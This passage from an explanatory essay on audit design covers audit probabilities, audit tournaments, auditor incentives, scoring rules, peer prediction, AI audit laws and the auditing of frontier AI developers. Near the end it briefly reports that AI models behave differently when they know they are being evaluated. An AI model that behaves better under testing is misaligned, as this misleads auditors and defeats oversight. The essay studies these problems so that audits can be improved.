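Estornell and colleagues consider one applicant lying while everyone else is honest. In the opening example, ten audits are enough to deter that applicant, although mass lying is also an equilibrium. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, instead assume that people settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the appraiser.

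Each person has one of several ordered types, and the appraiser pays more to people who report higher ones. He first commits to an audit probability for each reported type, which people see before they report. An audit always exposes a lie, and the penalty depends on the type the liar claimed and is at least as large as the payment. The population is so large that no individual affects the totals.

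A false claim of type *k* is worth

pay(*k*) − *p*ₖ × pen(*k*)

to anyone who makes it, where *p*ₖ is the probability of an audit. People whose honest payment is higher than the value of the best lie are therefore honest, and everybody below them tells that lie.

Say there are three types with payments of 1, 2 and 3 and penalties of 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. To keep everyone honest, the appraiser must make every lie worth less than 1 by auditing slightly more than 29% of claims to the middle type and 44% of claims to the top type. If he lets the lowest type lie, he needs to audit only 22% of top claims and no middle ones. In one of Das and colleagues' simulations, when almost everyone was of the highest type, the appraiser did best by letting the others claim it too, because the audits needed to stop them would have cost more than the lies.

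To find the best policy when each audit has a cost, the appraiser first chooses the lowest type he wants to keep honest and the type that everyone below it will claim. For each pair, his payoff changes linearly as he raises the value of lying, so one end of the permitted range must be best. This leaves 12 policies to check when there are three types and 40,200 when there are 200, few enough for a computer to check very quickly.

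However, the appraiser must stay slightly inside the range. In one example, half the people have a low type with a payment of 1, and half have a high type with a payment of 2. The penalty for falsely claiming the high type is 4, so low types gain by lying if the audit probability is below 0.25. Just above 0.25, the appraiser's payoff is almost 1.875. At exactly 0.25, low types do equally well whether or not they lie, and in the worst equilibrium they all lie, reducing his payoff to 0.25. Auditing slightly more often than the theoretical minimum prevents this and lowers his payoff only slightly.

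If the appraiser has a fixed budget of *B* audits for *n* people, a critical level is

*n* × (highest payment − next-highest payment)/penalty for falsely claiming the highest type.

At or below this level, it is an equilibrium under any audit policy for everyone to claim the highest type. If they all do, the appraiser can audit each with a probability of at most *B*/*n*, which isn't enough to deter even those with the least to gain. His best response is to use all his audits on these claims and collect what penalties he can. In the opening example, a liar gains 10 from the lie and an audit costs him 50 in all, so the critical level is 100 × 10/50 = 20 audits, as before.

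With a larger budget, the appraiser can get any equilibrium he can afford by making his policy depend on the overall pattern of reports:

- If the reports match the pattern he wants, he audits as planned.
- If they don't, and more people claim the highest type than truly have it, he spends the whole budget on those claims.
- In all other cases, he audits nobody.

No unwanted pattern can then be an equilibrium. If too many people claimed the highest type, the audits would make falsely claiming it worth less than claiming the next type down, so nobody would falsely claim it. If too few people claimed it, there would be no audits, and everyone would claim the highest type.

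This solution depends on the appraiser knowing exactly how many people have each type. In a group of 100, chance would usually make the pattern differ from his prediction, and under his rule he might then audit nobody. Das and colleagues leave small groups and imperfect audits for future work. Until someone solves those problems, a promise to audit a fixed share of claims seems safer, even though it may require more capacity.

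### Exclusion instead of fines

An organiser who allocates a resource repeatedly can spread his audits over time. The simplest mechanism in *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* is the one from the last section, with a constant audit rate and permanent exclusion for liars. The organiser audits only winners, and only after it is too late to take the resource back.

A constant rate wastes audits on people who already have good reason to be honest. If the resource is worth at most 1 in any round, an audit probability of about

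1/(what the person expects to gain in the remaining rounds)

is enough to deter a lie. Someone who expects to gain 0.2 per round has 100 to lose with 500 rounds left, so the organiser needs to audit only 1% of her wins. With 50 rounds left, he needs to audit 10%, and with five left, all of them. After that, exclusion costs her less than a lie could gain, and nothing will deter her. But he audits every win by then, so she can lie successfully only once.

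The organiser doesn't know what people expect to gain, so in the full mechanism it estimates this from how often each person wins. At first it audits all of a person's wins. Once it has an estimate, it asks everyone whether the estimate is badly wrong. If the estimate is too high, the person will face too few audits, and her rivals will object because they would lose wins if she lied. If it is too low, she will face too many audits and will object herself. If anyone objects, the estimation starts again.

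The table compares the guarantees for four people. The loss is how much less total value the mechanism produces than always giving the resource to the person who values it most. For the adaptive mechanism, we assume that all four win equally often, that at least one of them always values the resource at 0.5 or more, and that the estimates are correct. The audit counts exclude the estimation period.

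| | Constant rate of 10% | Adaptive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible loss | 120 | 16 |
| Average audits in 1,000 rounds | 100 | about 875 |
| Average audits in 1,000,000 rounds | 100,000 | about 4,600 |

The loss doesn't grow with the number of rounds under either mechanism. Under the adaptive mechanism, the number of audits grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, but the safety margins in its formula are so large that it would audit nearly every win over 1,000 rounds. It has an advantage only when the same few people compete for a very long time. The constant-rate mechanism's guarantee also covers every equilibrium, whereas the adaptive mechanism has been proven only to have at least one good equilibrium.

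The adaptive mechanism still works if winners can inflate the audit result by a limited amount. Everyone then exaggerates by that amount, which leaves the order of the reports unchanged.

### Comparing reports with those of peers

An appraiser can use any information he already has to decide whom to audit. In a *competitive* audit scheme, a party is more likely to be audited if its report looks low compared with those of its peers. Gilpatric, Vossler and McKee (2011), in *Regulatory enforcement with competitive endogenous audit mechanisms*, developed two such schemes, which compare parties using either what they disclose or imperfect signals of their efforts to comply. In their laboratory experiments, participants reported more under these schemes than under random audits.

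Cason, Friesen and Gangadharan (2014), in *Regulatory Performance of Audit Tournaments and Compliance Observability*, also let participants choose how much to produce. They put 120 students into groups of five for 25 periods. In each period, a student chose an output between 0 and 40, which earned her money but imposed a cost on the whole group. She then reported her output and paid 0.70 experimental dollars per reported unit. The computer audited two of the five and fined anyone who had concealed output, with a larger fine for each further unit.

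Under random audits, each student had a 40% chance of being audited. In the tournament, the computer estimated each student's output, with a random error of up to 17 units in either direction, and audited the two students whose reports were furthest below its estimates.

Under random audits, a student who cares only about her expected earnings conceals output until 40% of the fine for one more unit equals the 0.70 she saves by not reporting it. In the tournament, concealing another unit also raises her chance of an audit by about three percentage points, so she stops sooner. With the same number of audits, the theory predicts that she will produce 30 units under both systems but conceal 21 under random audits and only 8.9 in the tournament.

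The students concealed about 15 units on average under random audits. The amount rose over time and was close to the prediction by the last five periods. In the tournament, they concealed about a third as much, roughly half the predicted amount, and this didn't increase with experience. They also produced less, contrary to the theory. The groups achieved 77% of the highest possible total benefit in the tournament and 61% under random audits.

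The tournament made lies smaller but not much rarer. Under both schemes, roughly 70–90% of students concealed something in a given period, and no student was honest in all 25 periods. Such a scheme would help an appraiser a lot if they need a reasonably accurate figure, but this experiment doesn't show that fewer people would lie when the appraiser needs a truthful yes or no.

Each audit uncovered an average of 5.7 concealed units in the tournament and 15.0 under random audits. The tournament targeted audits better, since unaudited students had concealed only 3.3 units on average. Its audits uncovered less because students concealed less overall, so a regulator that compared schemes by the amount uncovered per audit would wrongly prefer random audits.

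Cason and colleagues also showed half the students photographs of their group members, along with the true output of those who had been audited. This had no significant effect on output or reporting. 30% of students said financial penalties were extremely important to their choices in the experiment, compared with 7% for social concerns.

*Competitive vs. Random Audit Mechanisms in Environmental Regulation* (Goeschl, Oestreich and Soldà, 2021) reports an experiment with 131 participants in which competitive audits always led to more truthful reports than random ones. The published version, *Compliance and Truthfulness* (2023), adds that competitive audits, unlike random ones, can use what firms know about each other's emissions.

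### Collusion and genuine differences

In a tournament, a firm that reports more makes its rivals more likely to be audited, so the firms would all benefit if they all reported less. If the five members of a group conceal equal amounts, each has a 40% chance of being audited, however large that amount is. A group that could enforce an agreement would therefore conceal the 21 units predicted for random audits, and the tournament would do no better than random audits. Such an agreement is fragile, because each member can shift the risk to the others by concealing slightly less than agreed.

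The students in Cason and colleagues' experiment stayed in the same groups and saw each other's reports, so they had some chance to develop such an understanding. But they concealed less than the theory predicts for people acting alone. They interacted only through computers, so the result is weak evidence about companies that meet regularly and can reward each other.

Collusion could also weaken the adaptive mechanism for repeated allocation. It relies on rivals to object when someone faces too few audits, but they might agree to stay silent and take turns lying. The proof covers only one person changing her behaviour at a time.

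Comparing reports also fails when the parties really do differ. Suppose five firms emit 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 tonnes, and a regulator without independent estimates audits the two lowest reports. If the others are honest, the dirtiest firm can report 21 tonnes and conceal 29 without any risk of an audit, because both audits go to the two cleanest firms. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* makes the same point about repeated allocation. When people's needs come from different distributions, one person's reports are no evidence of whether another is honest.

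The tournament in the experiment avoids this problem because it compares each report with an estimate of that student's own output. An honest low report looks too low only if the estimate is too high. Random errors in the estimates spread the audits among honest firms, but a regulator who consistently overestimates one firm's emissions will keep auditing that firm, and its rivals can conceal more.

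Gilpatric, Vossler and Liu (2015), in *Using competition to stimulate regulatory compliance*, allow for real differences between firms in a scheme where they compete to avoid becoming targets for future audits. A regulator could also compare only firms of similar size and technology. But narrower groups contain fewer firms, which makes it easier for them to agree on what to report.

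## Getting honest reports from the auditor

So far, we have assumed that an audit either reveals the truth or makes mistakes at random. But many auditors are private firms, and if their income comes from the company they audit, their mistakes may all favour that company. The appraiser then has to give both the owner and the auditor a reason to be honest.

A rule against paying auditors more for a favourable report doesn't remove their incentive to give one, because the report can affect whether the company rehires them. Suppose an audit firm makes a profit of 1 on each annual audit and has a 90% chance of being rehired after a favourable report. If all its reports are favourable, it can expect nine more audits. If one unfavourable report cuts its chance of being rehired the next year to 50%, it can expect only five, even if all its later reports are favourable. An honest unfavourable report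 therefore costs the firm four years' profit on average, even though this year's fee is the same either way.

The regulator could repeat a random 20% of audits and ban any firm that had lied. For a firm with no other clients, a false favourable report is still worth 0.8 × 9 = 7.2, which is more than 5. A banned firm would also lose any other clients, but this deters lying only if their future work is worth at least 11 in total. The firm therefore needs two more clients like this one before the ban deters it, and a firm with a single large client is the hardest to deter.

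### An experiment with pollution auditors

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2012), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested another arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. The experiment covered 473 plants and lasted two years. Plants in the control group went on choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other plants, the researchers changed several things:

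- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They had independent staff repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements, a procedure known as back-checking.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors more if their readings were close to the back-checks.

Under the existing system, auditors hired by the plants reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (dust and soot), but back-checks showed that the true figure was 59%. Even if every violation they reported was real, the auditors missed about seven in eight. Duflo and colleagues also found that many of the reported readings were just below the limit. Careless measurement would have put errors on both sides of the limit, so this pattern suggests that auditors chose their figures to let plants pass.

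Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants then reduced their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts among the worst polluters. The researchers measured these emissions in a separate survey, so this result doesn't rely on the auditors' reports.

The researchers chose at random which plants got the new arrangement, so the experiment is strong evidence that the whole package worked. It doesn't show how much each part contributed, because every plant in the treatment group got a randomly assigned auditor, central payment and back-checks together. An auditor with a guaranteed fee might have been honest without back-checks, or back-checks might have been enough even if plants had still paid their auditors. Pay for accuracy started later, but comparing the second year with the first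 doesn't isolate its effect either, because auditors were also learning how the back-checks worked.

The experiment does help determine whether the new arrangement changed auditors' behaviour or just brought in more honest auditors. Some audit firms worked for plants in both groups, and they reported more truthfully at the plants to which the researchers had assigned them. So the same firm could be honest or dishonest depending on its incentives.

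### Paying for accuracy when the truth comes out later

An appraiser who eventually learns the truth can use it to set the auditor's pay. Suppose an auditor reports a probability *q* that a product will fail a later test. Let *x* be 1 if the product fails and 0 if it passes. The quadratic score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, pays

1 − (*x* − *q*)².

If the auditor believes that the probability of failure is 0.3, its average pay depends on its report as follows.

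| Reported probability | Pay if the product fails | Pay if it passes | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 (honest) | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

In general, an auditor who believes the probability is *p* and reports *q* gets an average of

1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)².

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is smallest when *q* equals *p*. A payment rule is a *proper scoring rule* if no other report beats the honest one, and it is *strictly* proper if every other report does worse. Some reasonable-looking rules are not proper. If the auditor's pay were 1 minus the distance between *x* and *q*, an auditor who believed the probability was 0.3 would expect 0.58 for reporting 0.3 and 0.70 for reporting zero.

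Proper scoring rules depend on convexity, as the Isotonic Mechanism does. For any fixed report, the auditor's average pay is a weighted average of two fixed amounts, so its graph against *p* is a straight line. The auditor can get the highest of these lines at each value of *p* by choosing its report, and the maximum of a set of straight lines is convex. If honesty is always best, an honest auditor's average pay equals this maximum, so it must be a convex function of the auditor's belief. With the quadratic score, this pay is 1 − *p*(1 − *p*), which falls from 1 at *p* = 0 to 0.75 at *p* = 0.5 and then rises back to 1 at *p* = 1.

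The argument also works in reverse. The appraiser can choose any smooth convex curve *G*, with slope *G*′, and pay

*G*(*q*) + (1 − *q*) × *G*′(*q*) if the product fails,

*G*(*q*) − *q* × *G*′(*q*) if it passes.

The average pay from reporting *q* is then *G*(*q*) + (*p* − *q*) × *G*′(*q*), which is the value at *p* of the tangent to the curve at *q*. A convex curve never lies below its tangents, so no report earns more on average than the honest one, which earns *G*(*p*). Under the Isotonic Mechanism, the appraiser has to assume that the owner's payoff is convex, but here he creates the convexity by choosing how to pay the auditor.

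Convexity also rewards an auditor for investigating. An auditor whose probability is 0.3 expects a payment of 0.79. If a closer look would move that probability to 0.1 or 0.5 with equal chance, the expected payment from looking is 0.83. The appraiser can multiply all payments by a constant *k* large enough that the gain, 0.04*k*, exceeds the cost of the extra work.

However, a scoring rule doesn't remove the auditor's interest in pleasing the company. Suppose each reduction in the reported probability brings a proportional gain in future business, worth *b* for a reduction from 1 to 0. The auditor then does best to report

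*q* = *p* − *b*/(2*k*),

or zero if this is negative. With *b* = 4 and *k* = 10, an auditor who believes 0.3 reports 0.1. If *k* is 100, it reports 0.28. Accuracy pay therefore shrinks the distortion, while assigning auditors centrally would remove its cause.

Honest reports are harder to get for rare disasters. An auditor who puts the chance of a disaster at 1% and reports zero loses only 0.0001 × *k* on average under the quadratic score. A logarithmic score pays according to the logarithm of the probability that the auditor gave to the actual outcome, so the same auditor would face an unlimited loss if the disaster happened. But an audit firm can't lose more than it owns.

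### Paying for agreement when it doesn't

If nobody will ever learn the truth, the appraiser can have two auditors examine the same thing and compare their reports. Suppose 5% of systems have a serious flaw and each auditor, working independently, reaches the right conclusion 90% of the time. Each then finds a flaw in 14% of systems. If one auditor finds a flaw, the other has only a 36% chance of finding one too, because most apparent flaws are false alarms. If the first finds none, the other has a 10% chance of finding one.

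Paying the auditors whenever they agree would not work here, because an auditor who had found a flaw would have a 36% chance of being paid if they reported it and a 64% chance if they kept quiet.

*Peer prediction*, a method that Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, solves this by using each auditor's report to forecast the other's. If the first auditor reports a flaw, the appraiser forecasts a 0.36 probability that the second will report one too. If the first reports that the system is sound, the forecast is 0.10. He then pays the first auditor the forecast's quadratic score, using the second auditor's report as the outcome. If the second auditor is honest, these forecasts match the first auditor's beliefs after each finding, so the first earns the most on average by also being honest.

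Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, but there are others.

| What both auditors do | Average pay of each |
|---|---|
| Report what they find | 0.89 |
| Always report "sound" | 0.99 |
| Always report "flaw" | 0.59 |

If the second auditor always reports "sound", the first gets 0.99 for also reporting "sound" and 0.87 for reporting a flaw. The method rewards predictable reports, and a report that never changes is easier to predict than an honest one. Two auditors who skipped the inspection and approved everything would earn more than two who inspected, in addition to what they would save by not inspecting.

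An appraiser with many similar systems can correct for this by paying auditors according to how often their reports on the same system agree, minus how often their reports on different systems agree. Auditors who always report "sound" agree every time in both comparisons, so they earn nothing. Honest auditors agree 82% of the time on the same system and 76% of the time on different systems, so they earn 0.06 on average.

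But auditors might still agree about something other than safety. If both reported a flaw whenever a system's documentation was unusually long, and this was true of half the systems, they would agree on every shared system and on half of the unrelated ones. They would get 0.50, far more than for honest work. They could do this without colluding if both relied on the same material from the developer, so peer prediction is safest as a supplement to occasional checks of whether their reports are true.

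### Who chooses and pays the auditors of AI developers

Illinois and California passed laws on AI auditors in 2026. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits of *large frontier developers*, defined as companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In July 2026, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) described it as the only AI law in the US that required third-party audits.

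California's governor signed two bills into law on 9 September 2026. SB 813 sets up a system for officially recognising *independent verification organizations*, or verifiers (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). AB 1405 creates a public register of firms that audit AI systems for compliance with state law (text in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026).

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
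|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers have an audit? | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | No | No, but auditors must register from 2029 |
| Who may pay? | The developer | The company under assessment, at market rates | The company under audit, if the fee is reasonable |
| Limits on the auditor's interests | Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and pay can't depend on the result | Pay can't depend on the result | No interest that would be expected to impair independence |

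None of these provisions requires auditors to be assigned to developers, paid from a common fund or checked by repeating a random sample of their audits. In Illinois, the developer hires the auditor. The ban on result-based pay covers this year's fee, but the developer can still choose a different firm next year, so an auditor like the one in the opening example would still lose four years' profit by reporting honestly.

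Illinois also makes it hard for the state to check an auditor's work. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the full report. The legislature did expect some full reports to reach officials, since it exempted those reports from freedom-of-information requests, but developers are only required to keep them.

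AB 1405 goes further by barring auditors from auditing their own work or negotiating a job with the company during an audit. It also bars anyone from auditing a subject they were responsible for as an employee in the past 12 months. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit, but the final version doesn't, so an auditor who hopes for such a job still has a reason to be lenient.

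The law makes some later checking possible. Auditors must describe any important gaps in their access and keep the evidence for their findings for ten years. Anyone can report misconduct, and the state can investigate the auditor and remove it from the register. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead.

SB 813 makes using a verifier voluntary, as the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* notes. By 2028, a state agency must set the criteria for recognising verifiers and the procedures for suspending them, for example over conflicts of interest or false statements in audit reports. If somebody sues a developer over harm from its system, the court can consider an audit, but the audit doesn't settle the case. A developer that expects such lawsuits may prefer a verifier with a reputation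 for rigour, because a lenient audit would carry less weight in court. A developer that only wants a certificate to show its customers has less reason to choose a rigorous verifier.

The Associated Press reported that President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on 29 September 2026 that provides for an external auditor. Because the accord is voluntary, it can't legally prevent a company from dropping an auditor whose findings it dislikes.

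A proposed federal law, the FRONTIER Act, could change who oversees these auditors. It would require the largest developers to retain licensed verifiers, who would report to federal overseers. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bill with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees the same day. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.

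By 29 November, the sponsors were rewriting the bill and had not released the new text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The original version would have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers in areas including third-party audits. The revised plan, which Trahan outlined on 19 November, would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. Illinois will let developers comply with a federal law instead of its own, but only if the federal audit requirements are at least roughly as strict.

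### Should developers choose their own verifiers?

In an essay first published by AI Frontiers as *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the legal research organisation LawAI argues against letting developers choose and pay the verifiers that certify them. Most current proposals would allow this, which gives verifiers a financial reason to set low standards. The essay says that SB 813 had failed, but it describes an earlier version of the bill that would have protected certified developers from lawsuits. California enacted the bill without that protection. Connecticut came closer to the original idea with a pilot programme of up to five verifiers, whose certificates will help companies in court but not fully protect them.

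Defenders of the model argue that specialised verifiers would understand AI systems better than a government agency would, and that fixed rules would soon be out of date. Fathom, a nonprofit that drafted model legislation for such a system, says the FRONTIER Act would hold verifiers to account by letting the government revoke their licences when their work "does not hold up in the field". Verifiers would compete to develop better methods, and one that approved dangerous systems would eventually lose its business.

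This reply depends on how often bad work is discovered. In the opening example, a ban deterred an audit firm with two other clients when the regulator repeated 20% of audits. If a false report is exposed only when something goes visibly wrong, and the chance of that is 2%, the firm needs more than 20 other clients before the threat of a ban outweighs the gain from lying. There are probably too few large frontier developers for a verifier to have that many clients. Competition doesn't help much either, because when developers choose their own verifier, a verifier can win clients by being lenient as well as by doing good work. A licensing system would be much more convincing if the regulator also repeated a random sample of audits, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

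LawAI would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. A developer could still look for the insurer with the most favourable view of its risks, but an insurer that set its premium too low would lose money when claims came in. This ties the insurer's earnings to how well its risk estimates match real outcomes, and it should work well for accidents that are frequent and small enough for insurers to cover.

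Insurance works less well for very large disasters. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, so that a fair premium would be $1 billion. An insurer with only $10 billion can't lose more than that, so it breaks even at a premium of $100 million, a tenth of the fair amount. The law could require insurers to hold more capital or spread the risk among many of them, but the damage from the worst disasters may be more than any group of insurers could cover.

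Regulators could also keep competing verifiers but stop developers from choosing between them. Developers would pay into a fund, and the regulator would assign each developer a qualified verifier at random. Verifiers would then have no reason to compete for clients by being lenient. However, a regulator might find only a few verifiers with enough expertise, and those few might also sell other services to the companies they audit. Random assignment would do little good if a verifier expected to earn more from a developer's consulting contracts than from the audit.

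## Applying these mechanisms to the safety audits of AI developers

However independent an auditor is, it can judge a developer only on what it is able to see. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe audits in which outside experts with deep access to non-public information check a leading developer's safety claims and practices. These audits cover four kinds of risk:

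- misuse, such as cyberattacks
- unintended behaviour by an AI system
- theft of models or data, or tampering with them
- social harms, such as emotional dependence on AI

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one system can mislead people about the rest. A developer may have research models, previews for business partners and internal tools with broader permissions than its public product. An auditor could correctly find the public product safe and never see a riskier internal tool. An audited system can also become less safe if the developer later gives it a new tool or relaxes a filter.

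They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers of an audit how far they can rely on it.

| Level | Length | What the auditor works from | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Outside access to several versions of a system, some internal documents, company statements that it largely takes on trust | Any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months | Partial access to the system's internals, samples of training logs, staff interviews, its own repeats of some company tests | Undisclosed training runs, problems outside the samples |
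| AAL-3 | Years | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, internal messages about safety | Deception that also compromises the monitoring |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000–$600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and possibly several million dollars a year at AAL-3 and AAL-4. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable and recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They thought AAL-3 was very difficult at best and AAL-4 was not yet feasible.

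### What auditors have seen in practice

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies gave METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models. METR could also read the models' raw chains of thought, the text a model writes while working on a problem. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could publish.

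On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced a longer arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they can use some of the same resources as OpenAI's researchers, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, depending on what each assessment needs. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months inside the company, investigating whether models try to undermine developers' methods of controlling them. Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

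OpenAI keeps considerable control over what the assessors see. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility, and that it chooses which employees Apollo can speak to. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx points out that no assessor can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes that it falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive promised in September.

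The Apollo pilot is about as long as an AAL-2 audit and has some of the same access. But an AAL-2 auditor samples the evidence and assumes the samples are representative. That assumption is harder to justify if the developer chooses the witnesses.

### Ranking systems before the tests

A developer probably knows things about its systems that these tests would miss, so a regulator might ask it for a ranking. Nobody appears to have published a proposal to use the Isotonic Mechanism in safety audits. The following design is therefore an inference from Su's theorem:

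1. The regulator lists the systems to be audited.
2. The developer ranks them from safest to least safe.
3. The auditor tests every system and gives each one a raw score for safety.
4. The regulator pools any scores that contradict the ranking and bases his decisions on the adjusted scores.

Suppose systems A, B and C have true safety scores of 9, 6 and 3, the pass mark is 5 and the tests make no errors. If the developer ranks them honestly, the scores stay the same, so A and B pass. If it reverses the order, the regulator averages the three scores and gives each system a 6, so all three pass. Which ranking is better for the developer depends on what it gains from the scores.

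| Developer's payoff | True ranking: 9, 6, 3 | Reversed ranking: 6, 6, 6 | Better report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the squared scores | 126 | 108 | True |
| Best score | 9 | 6 | True |
| Number of systems that pass | 2 | 3 | Reversed |
| 1 if all systems pass, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | Reversed |
| Lowest score | 3 | 6 | Reversed |

The sum of squares and the best score are both Schur-convex, so honesty would also be best on average if test errors are exchangeable. A developer competing for a safety prize might have such a payoff. But a regulator deciding which systems a company may release is more likely to use a pass mark, and then the developer gains by lying.

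This lie does more harm than the same lie at a conference, because it gets an unsafe system approved. It still works when the test scores have small errors: as long as no score is off by more than one point, system C always fails under the true ranking and always passes under the reversed one. A partial reordering can also work, since the order B, C, A gives every system a 6 when the scores have no errors.

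### Ranking safeguards

A developer could instead rank its safeguards, where each safeguard's score is the share of test attacks it blocks. Suppose three safeguards block 90%, 60% and 30% of attacks. The developer's incentive then depends on how the safeguards work together.

If an attacker has to get past all three safeguards and they work independently, 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.7, or 2.8%, of attacks succeed. If the developer reversed the ranking, the regulator would credit each safeguard with blocking 60% of attacks and calculate a success rate of 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, so the developer looks safer if it reports the true ranking.

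If each safeguard protects a different entrance, an attacker can choose the weakest one. An honest ranking shows that the safeguard there stops 30% of attacks, while the reversed ranking suggests that it stops 60%, so the developer does better by lying.

Ranking safeguards therefore seems more promising when they form successive layers. But an attack that gets past one filter may also get past the next, and then multiplying the shares of attacks that get past each filter makes the developer look safer than it is. Brundage and colleagues warn that components that are safe on their own may not be safe together, so the auditor would also have to test the whole set.

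### Do the assumptions hold?

Even with a suitable payoff, the theorem requires the developer to know which of its systems is safer. The developer has usually tested them more than any outsider has, but Brundage and colleagues cite the limits of developers' own understanding as one reason for outside audits. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research says it is very difficult to make test results informative about behaviour outside the tested settings.

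Developers are likely to be least certain about their newest models. Like the author with the speculative paper, a developer with a convex payoff could therefore gain by ranking a new model above an older one that is probably safer.

The developer must also submit the ranking before it can predict the test errors. If it has already run the auditor's tests itself, its ranking may be a forecast of their results instead of an opinion about safety.

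Auditors can make this harder by keeping their tests private. Brundage and colleagues recommend that tests run in secure environments the developer can't observe, and that developers commit not to view, keep or train on the test questions without the auditor's consent. Repeated audits make secrecy harder to maintain, because a developer that sees last year's scores can learn which of its systems the tests tend to favour.

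Ranking systems by safety also requires a common scale. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* lists the areas that outside testers examined for GPT-5, including long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and offensive cybersecurity. One model may be better than another at refusing to help with cyberattacks but more likely to deceive its users. The regulator could ask for a separate ranking in each area, but would still have to decide how much each area matters.

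A common scale isn't enough if the developer earns more from some systems than from others. As with an author's papers, these unequal weights are harmless when the better item is also the more valuable one. But a company's main product may well be less safe than a research model that earns little.

The test errors may not be exchangeable. Apollo reports that its earlier work with OpenAI showed that models behave differently when they are aware they are being evaluated. If only the newest model recognises the tests and behaves better during them, its score will be too high, and a developer that expects this has a reason to rank it too high. In NPR's report, the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel says that results become more variable as evaluators move from testing a single model to a whole system or several AI agents working together. The errors for an agent with many tools may therefore follow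 a different pattern from those for a simple chatbot.

In simulations by Su and colleagues, the Isotonic Mechanism improved the accuracy of scores by a similar percentage when some reviewers were biased. But this doesn't show that owners would still rank honestly if they knew about the bias.

The mechanism also cannot correct scores that the developer has influenced. If a developer withholds records of system C's failures and the auditor gives C a 5.5 instead of a 3, the scores are 9, 6 and 5.5. The honest ranking has the same order as these scores, so the regulator changes nothing and all three systems pass.

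Finally, the developer must not be able to choose which systems are on the list. A developer with only B and C can't get both past the mark, because their pooled score is 4.5. If it adds system A, perhaps a simple chatbot that was easy to make safe, it can get all three approved by reversing the ranking. It could also leave out its most dangerous system. A regulator can specify what the list must include, as METR did when it asked for each company's most capable internal models. But under Brundage and colleagues' scheme, auditors working below AAL-3 can't reliably detect major undisclosed training runs.

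Private tests could largely solve the timing problem. Current audits are much further from meeting the conditions on access and on the choice of systems.

### A ranking doesn't show whether any system is safe

A developer whose systems deserve 9, 6 and 3 gives the same ranking as one whose systems deserve 4, 3 and 2, so the regulator has to learn from the tests whether any system is above the pass mark. If the tests overrate each of the weaker developer's systems by three points, those systems score 7, 6 and 5. All three then pass despite being unsafe, even though the errors are exchangeable and the ranking is correct.

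Pooling can't correct a shared error. Such errors are a realistic danger because a developer may train all its systems with similar methods, and they may all behave better during tests.

If the regulator tries to get information about levels by adding a reference system with a known score to the ranking, the developer has a reason to lie. Suppose the reference scores 5 and the developer's own system deserves a 4. The developer can rank its system above the reference, and pooling will raise its score to 4.5. The reference loses half a point, but the developer doesn't care about that. Comparing one's own system with a fixed standard amounts to answering a question about a single item, so Su's negative result for single items applies.

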